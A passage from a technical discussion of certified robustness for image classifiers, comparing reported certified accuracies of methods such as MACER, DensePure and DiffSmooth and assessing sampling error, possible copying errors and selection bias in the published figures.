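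- **Noise-trained ResNet-50.** Cohen and colleagues' results with 100,000 samples are 29% at radius 1.5 and 12% at 3.0. With 10,000 samples, Zhang and colleagues measured 25.4% and 10.4% on the published networks. Both radii can lie close to the sampling ceiling, so the number of samples probably explains part of the difference.
- **MACER.** This training method, which maximizes the certified radius directly, scores 31% at radius 1.5 in Carlini and colleagues' comparison and 37% in Zhang and colleagues'. The higher figure, along with those at radii 2.0 and 3.0, matches what Carlini and colleagues list for a different method, so it may be a copying error.

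### How small a difference is measurable

When two methods each certify about half of their own 500 images, the difference between their certified accuracies has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. In the main table, DensePure leads DiffSmooth by less than 5 points at every radius, so no single gap is clearly larger than chance could produce.

Testing both methods on the same images gives a more precise comparison, because images that both methods certify or both miss don't affect the difference. If, at radius 1.5, DensePure certified 48 images that DDS missed and missed 10 that DDS certified, its net gain would be 38 out of 500, the reported 7.6 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Xiao and colleagues likely used the same 500 images for both methods, and if so, DensePure's gain over its own baseline is probably real. Readers could check this if papers published the certified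 radius for every test image.

Choosing the best setting at each radius also inflates the scores slightly. At radius 2.0, Zhang and colleagues tried four levels of second noise with BEiT-large and got 32.4%, 34.0%, 37.6% and 35.4%. The main table reports 37.6%, which may be higher than the neighboring values partly by chance. Choosing the settings on one set of images and reporting the score on another would remove this bias.

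Larger test sets would settle the close comparisons, but DensePure currently needs too much compute to make them practical. For the gap between DensePure's 77.8% and DiffSmooth's 77.2% at radius 0.5 to equal two standard errors, each method would need a separate test set of about 39,000 images. Certifying that many with DensePure would take about 1.6 million GPU-hours.
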